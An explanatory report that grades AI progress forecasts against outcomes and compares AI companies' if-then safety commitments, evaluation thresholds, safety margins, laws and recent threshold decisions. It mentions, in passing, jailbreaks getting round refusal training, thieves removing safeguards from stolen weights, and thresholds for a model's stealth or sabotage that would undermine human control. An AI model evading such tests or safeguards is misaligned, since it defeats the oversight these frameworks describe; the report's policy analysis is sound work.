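Benchmark scores are especially hard to forecast because of how they tend to rise. If a model's odds of answering correctly double at regular intervals, a score of 2% will go to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%. The first step adds two points and the last adds 17, so a forecaster who counts points over the first two steps will see almost no progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to a version of this mistake, not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as big a jump as going from 10% to 20%. Extending the trend avoids the problem only if the forecaster plots the scores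 on the right scale.

### One Olympiad result, several verdicts

The tournament treated the Olympiad threshold as having fallen in July 2025, as did AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. The site scored a forecast of gold by 2025 as a hit because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had earned 35 of 42 points.

The Manifold and Polymarket questions described earlier resolved the opposite way, or looked almost certain to, because one required a publicly accessible model and the other relied on two separate AI contests.

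A forecast of 2.3% would get a Brier score of 0.95 on the tournament's question, which resolved "Yes", and 0.0005 on one that resolved "No" (lower is better). Brier scores from different platforms are therefore not comparable just because the questions have similar titles. The difference in wording does not excuse the superforecasters, who gave 2.3% for the wording that was easier to satisfy and would presumably have gone lower for the others.

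### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The tournament's forecasters had to look three years ahead, while a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked about a single year and drew a very different group. According to Epoch AI, most of the survey's 421 forecasters came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

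| Measure | Known at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
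| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because the close median mostly reflects people who knew about o3. OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score, reached within weeks, already exceeded the median forecast for the whole year from people who had answered before the announcement. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard had answered after o3.

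On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would mean the median forecast was a little too low.

Cybench was the clearest miss among the benchmarks. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. The survey also gave forecasters an outdated best score of 35%, when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. But even adding the 27 points of progress implied by the median forecast to 45% would have given only 72%.

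The forecasters were too optimistic only on SWE-bench Verified, and flawed problems in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Their median forecast was 88%, above the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit in February 2026. Before the audit, Epoch AI had written that flawed problems probably did not explain the shortfall, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the benchmark. But some models had seen the answers, so they could have solved flawed problems too.

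After Epoch AI published its analysis, the best OSWorld score was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Anyone who declares a threshold on a public leaderboard should allow time for such corrections before deciding whether it was reached.

The forecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting about half of what the companies earned. They had again started from an old number, an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result.

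People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This can happen because people who agree about next year's benchmark scores may still disagree about whether those scores bring human-level AI any closer.

### A question that lost its category

OpenAI rated how dangerous its models were in four categories, from Low to Critical. Forecasters in the survey also gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

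| Category and level | Median probability | Ruling | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, High | 40% | Void | None |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its rating system and stopped rating persuasion. The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. Because persuasion could no longer be rated High, the survey's organisers left the question void.

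A null prediction such as "OpenAI will not report a High rating for persuasion by the end of 2025" could easily have been misleading here. It came true as worded, so its author could have claimed success even though OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion. The organisers' ruling was fairer.

The ruling on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had less obvious grounds. The new system tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, so Binksmith and colleagues said in May that this question would be void as well. The final grading counted it as "Yes". That is defensible, since a later model seems to have met the substance of the old definition, but it greatly affects the forecasters' record. Their average Brier score on this set is 0.26 with the question, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, and 0.14 without it. Eli Lifland kept his own name off the leaderboard because he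 was in charge of the rulings.

Under the old definition, a model qualified as High if it either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningfully better help to somebody with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they paid too little attention to the second. Epoch AI links this mistake to a Forecasting Research Institute study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much help models could give.

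AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. It closed on 25 January, but the organisers cannot finish grading it until 2027 because its questions cover the whole year.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Greenblatt adapted to test Anthropic's claim, was written in April 2025 and included numerical predictions that could be checked. Its authors graded the first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

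Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they combined the results. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise dominate. This is reasonable, but declaring the weights in advance avoids having to defend them afterwards.

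Some individual results were far from the average. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The time horizon forecast could count as either a success or a failure, because the forecasters had published a graph with an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied. A strict judge would use the graph, since that is what readers saw, but the corrected version would be more useful for assessing the model.

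During 2025, the authors pushed back their estimates of when powerful AI would arrive. The scenario had placed the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's original pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project said that AI coding agents had improved faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. His forecast date moved earlier partly because progress was faster and partly because the requirement was easier, so it is useful that the update reported both.

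By November, Lifland and colleagues were instead surprised by how fast AI was progressing. They inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, a level the scenario had not reached until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of this.

The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. It is also a narrower measure than the 65%, so AI progress could be ahead of the scenario in how much AI contributes to research and behind it in company valuations or benchmark scores. But after a year of learning that their forecasts were too fast, the forecasters appear to have overcorrected on the number they cared about most.

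### LEAP and the moving time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. Since the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and eventually who was right.

In the survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had since scored 33%, so AI had reached the level forecast for 2030 by the time the institute published the results.

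A reader commented on the post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems in the set. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The improvement from one model to the next was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest. Even so, the experts had in effect expected that the best system would not solve five of the 15 until 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians for the stricter version, with 80% success:

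| Group | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest time horizon measured at the time was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was already most of the growth that experts expected by December, more than seven months later.

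Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in late October he thought this was on track. METR's newest figure, up to 27 hours in November, is for 50% success on a new set of tasks, and converting it to 80% success requires assuming how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. By the formula for METR's curve, a 50% time horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% time horizon of 6.75 hours if the steepness k is 1, but only 1.7 hours if k is 0.5. Both are estimates, but 6.75 hours is probably closer, because 1.7 hours is below what METR had already measured in May.

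A forecast about the longest published time horizon depends partly on which models METR measures and when. METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some releases. A null prediction on this measure could therefore hold because METR did not have time to measure a model that would have crossed the threshold.

### Asking a future panel to decide

Some of LEAP's questions have no benchmark to settle them. In its first survey, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer. Nobody can measure which scenario comes closest to reality, so the institute plans to ask the panelists at the end of 2030. The survey asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario.

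The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics correctly objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 15% if it does not, so her answer is (0.1 × 95%) + (0.9 × 15%), or 23%. A second expert gives rapid progress a 46% chance. He expects half the panel to vote for it if it happens and nobody if it does not, so his answer is 0.46 × 50%, which is also 23%. Because their answers are the same, readers of the survey cannot tell that the second expert thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as the first does.

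It is also doubtful that many people answered this way. The question came with more than three pages of scenarios, and at least one participant later said he had misread it. The answers could mix vote shares with ordinary probabilities.

The institute asked experts to predict a panel's vote so that every forecast could be scored against a definite answer. If it had asked how likely rapid progress was, people in 2030 could still have disagreed about the outcome. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report and announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

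A better version would still be settled by the vote, but would ask for the probability that a majority will choose "rapid". The institute's spring 2026 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes this form. It asks for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year when that will happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happens, a year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a year of 2047.

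The institute's post contains two different standards for AGI. In the main text, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes an AI that outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The second standard is higher because it uses top human performance, but vaguer because "the vast majority" is not a specific percentage. Panelists in the 2040s could reasonably vote differently depending on which standard they remembered.

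### Do the errors run one way?

Most forecasters have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. AI researchers may have made the largest error. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

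He compared several groups over the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18. The small collection of predictions on AI Forecast Ledger fits this pattern. Of the five it had settled by September, only the Olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim about superhuman AI by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, the site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold.

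Todd's comparison is itself biased, because many of the forecasts he discusses run to the end of 2026 or beyond. A forecast that is too low can be shown to be wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until its date arrives. Any tally made before the deadline will therefore contain a higher share of underestimates than the final one. This bias cannot explain the results from the 2022 tournament or the AI Digest survey, which graders scored after the deadline, but it is a reason to wait for the final 2026 results before deciding how large the error was.

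The direction of forecasters' errors also varies by subject. They underestimated AI companies' revenue twice. After the miss in 2025, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But the AI Digest forecasters expected three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. A sceptic who made null predictions about the wider economy would have a much better record than one who made them about benchmark scores.

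Superforecasters may not remain the group that expects the slowest progress. In the spring survey, they expected an 8-hour time horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Forecasters who learn from their misses will eventually stop missing in the same direction, so an author who takes today's median and moves the date earlier could overshoot, as *AI 2027* did with SWE-bench Verified.

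Forecasters can also say beforehand which thresholds would change their minds. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to imagine that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Imagining that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks changed neither group's forecast much, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The sample is too small for these results to be more than suggestive, but the month-long projects are the better threshold to declare, because the superforecasters would have to raise their forecast if AI reached it.

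The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, a median probability below 0.5%, while the experts gave more than 18%. The gap remained under the assumption that progress had tripled. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two groups.

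The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the odds on the experts' view should rise ninefold. If he does not, the odds on the superforecasters' view should rise by only about 9%, because both groups expected him not to.

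## How do AI companies' if-then commitments work?

If a robot cooks the three-course dinner in time, whoever made the null prediction has to admit they were wrong, but nobody has to do anything about robots. An if-then commitment also requires action. If its condition is met, the company must have safeguards in place or delay the model.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He argued that they can appeal to both sides of the dispute about AI progress. People who expect a dangerous capability soon will expect safeguards soon, while people who think it is decades away will expect the company to do little beyond running tests.

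### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

1. The threat is that many more people could attempt an attack, because they would no longer need help from one of the few human experts.
2. The tripwire is the capability that sets off the commitment. Here, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
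3. A cheaper test gives warning before a model reaches the tripwire.
4. The safeguards must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice. They must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.
5. If the company cannot provide these safeguards, it should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning test goes off.

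Companies' own policies usually add an escape clause that lets them go ahead without the full safeguards, typically when a competitor has already done so.

Both safeguards in the example are difficult. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round this with prompts known as jailbreaks, and a thief who has the weights can remove the training. This difficulty is a reason to commit in advance. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a company able to remove a risk quickly and cheaply should just do so as soon as the risk seems plausible.

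That second paper proposes criteria for choosing tripwires. The damage has to be very large, which Karnofsky takes to mean a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. It also has to stay large after society responds. AI-assisted fraud might fail this criterion, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Besides the expert adviser, his candidates are:

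- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each mind changed
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- finding or exploiting valuable new software vulnerabilities much faster
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research itself

Karnofsky presents these as a sketch, and says that none of the threats had yet received an in-depth public analysis.

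### Tests that can only rule a danger out

In the most direct test of the expert-adviser tripwire, researchers would give people without expertise the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody could responsibly run this test. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise participants by text message. This shows which steps people most need help with, and researchers can turn the transcripts into automated tests.

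In 2024, companies mostly used much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to make a good adviser, but one that can may still be unable to guide an amateur through months of practical work. These are therefore rule-out tests, which can show that a capability is absent but not that it is present.

The next table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds that a model has the dangerous capability.

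| Situation | Chance of failing if the capability is present | Chance of failing if it is absent | Probability of the capability after a fail | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful testers, modest models | 2% | 40% | 5% | 62% |
| Testers get poor performance out of the model | 20% | 50% | 29% | 62% |
| Careful testers, but nearly all models now pass | 2% | 5% | 29% | 51% |

The first row shows the test working as intended. In the second, a dangerous model sometimes fails because the testers used poor prompts or gave it too few tools, so a fail is much less reassuring. In the third, the test has saturated. Harmless models have become good enough to pass too, so testers learn almost nothing from a pass.

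Karnofsky's answer to the third problem is a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For the expert adviser, the model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the real capability, but no practical test could then show that, so Karnofsky thinks the company should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it. A limit eval also gives people designing easier-to-run tests a clear target, because each of those tests should measure something a model needs to pass the limit eval.

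Since a model can improve between tests, companies also need a safety margin. Anthropic tried to quantify this margin in its first policy. The company would test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. It would set the warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. A model just below the warning level could then undergo a fourfold increase before the next test and still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability.

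The calculation works only if someone can measure the margin. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. Some tests also left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure from the policy that October.

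Google DeepMind's current margin is more flexible. The company sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges it still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means changing the threshold after seeing the result.

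### Who has to prove what?

When a company reports that a model is below a threshold, it is making a null claim that this model, tested in this way, does not have the dangerous capability. The claim has no deadline, but further training, better prompts or new tools can outdate it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds extend the claim into the future. If a model does not set one off, Google is in effect predicting that no version will reach the critical level before the company tests again.

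When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model has the capability. If the company must show that the capability is absent, say by getting the probability below 9%, it has failed and must add safeguards. But if a critic must show that the capability is present, say by getting the probability above 50%, the company can carry on. The two rules give opposite results for any probability between 9% and 50%.

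Companies have put the burden of proof in different places, sometimes within one document. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which puts the burden on the company. But its current threshold for automated AI research is met only "if we determine" that certain things have happened, so it can remain unmet while the company is uncertain. Google DeepMind has a lower-level threshold for stealth that a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's definitions describe what a model can do, which seems to require showing that a capability is present. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out such capabilities in its Astra model, before it had shown that they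 were present.

Putting the burden of proof on the company is safer, but the burden becomes harder to meet as models improve. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. A company can also lighten its burden by not stating how sure it has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 text, argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework isn't much of a commitment.

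### From one policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. That policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

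Later in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. In extreme cases, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments were voluntary.

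Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published policies by December 2025, so at least eight signatories had none. Nine of the 12 included capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

### The current wordings compared

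The next table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework uses two levels, High and Critical. It may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

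| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons capability | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential; a second threshold covers novel weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the engineering without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
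| AI research capability | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Critical: fully automates AI research, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
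| Other capabilities covered | Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, manipulation, stealth |
| Trigger | The company's own determination, explained in risk reports every three to six months | A finding that the model has reached High or Critical | An alert threshold, followed by closer assessment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
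| Consequence | The company's planned safeguards; a firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Release only after the company judges the remaining risk acceptable; recommended security for the weights |
| How the text may change | The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes them with a log | The safety group recommends changes and company leaders decide | The company reviews the text at least once a year, and internal bodies review any new version |

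The three companies' commitments cover different dangers. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, for example, so a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's table.

The promise to delay has become more conditional since 2023. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now firmly commits to delaying only models past its AI research threshold, and only in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match their safeguards. It says it may also pause in other situations.

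Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The other two companies have related clauses. Google DeepMind may count a model's added risk as low if rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, but it must acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic's argument has some force, but these clauses weaken the commitments when competition is fiercest. If every company may relax its commitments after a rival does, one careless release can lead all of them to do so.

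### Which triggers could an outsider check?

The easiest trigger to check is a score on a public benchmark. METR found that the policies of xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies' policies. Magic promised to begin full testing for dangerous capabilities once a model passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Anyone with access to the model could check its score, but programming scores are only a rough guide to danger, and models soon exceed such thresholds.

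Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose descriptions that are closer to the danger but harder to check. An outsider could ask a public model questions about biology, but might learn only that it refuses to answer. A proper test needs a version without the refusal training, which only the company can supply. Even then, two fair-minded testers could disagree about what "significantly" or "meaningful" means.

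One helpful feature of the weapons thresholds is their fixed point of comparison. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses baselines such as the best models of 2023. If companies compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model crossing the threshold.

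Cyber capability is somewhat easier to check, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level can find new vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. An outside team with full access could test this, though it would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which count as well protected.

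The AI research thresholds contain the most exact numbers, but outsiders can check them least directly. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Outsiders can estimate the speed of progress from public benchmarks, but they can't easily tell whether it came from automation or from more staff and chips. The threshold also covers a doubling that the company only expects, and outsiders can't observe the company's expectations. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on that basis in November 2026.

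Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has a different weakness. A model reaches the threshold only after it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially sped up. This is easier to confirm but provides a late warning, so the company depends on its alert threshold to act in time. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomed the new lower-level thresholds but found the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

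Outsiders can check a company's procedures more easily than its models' capabilities. They can see whether Anthropic published a risk report on time and recorded each change to its policy. Anthropic also promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. If a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete text and comment publicly. That reviewer could catch a bad argument that the public cannot see, but the yearly review could not, because a company can follow every procedure and still be wrong about its model.

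### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some companies to write thresholds down, but mostly let the companies decide where to set them. GovAI notes that these laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company that follows the Code is therefore always making a null claim, that its model has not reached that tier, and must define a new tier if a model reaches the highest one. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing and for improvements after the test.

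The Code requires companies' frameworks to estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. A company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. This comes close to a legal requirement to make a null prediction, since a company that expects to reach a tier in 2028 is also saying that it probably won't do so in 2027. But companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is needed to deal with the risks. Regulators may therefore be the only outsiders able to compare the estimates with what happened.

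California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require measurable thresholds or predictions of when a model will reach them, so a company can satisfy it with a vague threshold. The state would probably find it easier to punish a company for breaking its own procedures than for wrongly concluding that a model was safe.

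New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

These rules can also restore a threshold that a company has dropped. OpenAI's main framework no longer rates persuasion, but in May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers that all signatories to the EU's Code must assess.

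## What happened when models neared the companies' thresholds?

An if-then commitment depends on a judgment about whether a model has a capability. When models neared the thresholds, companies often could not make a clear judgment. In most of the decisions below, a company either reported an early warning or acted because it could not show that a model was under the threshold.

| Date | Company and model | What the company concluded |
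|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out that the model gave significant help with chemical or biological weapons |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model set off the alert for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | It would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
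| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | It would treat the model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | The model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, though this was hard to show |
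| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | It could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, future models | It had met its AI research threshold, judging by the progress it expected |

### Acting on doubt in biology

Anthropic activated the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, although it had not found that the model could help an amateur make a weapon. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time that January to work on its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The company had the burden of proof, so this doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

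ASL-3 covers misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. To prevent theft, it protects the model's weights, for example by limiting how much data can leave its systems.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the part about theft. The old text already excused Anthropic from stopping "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new text extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider whom a state had compromised. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and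 only a few employees could steal a model anyway.

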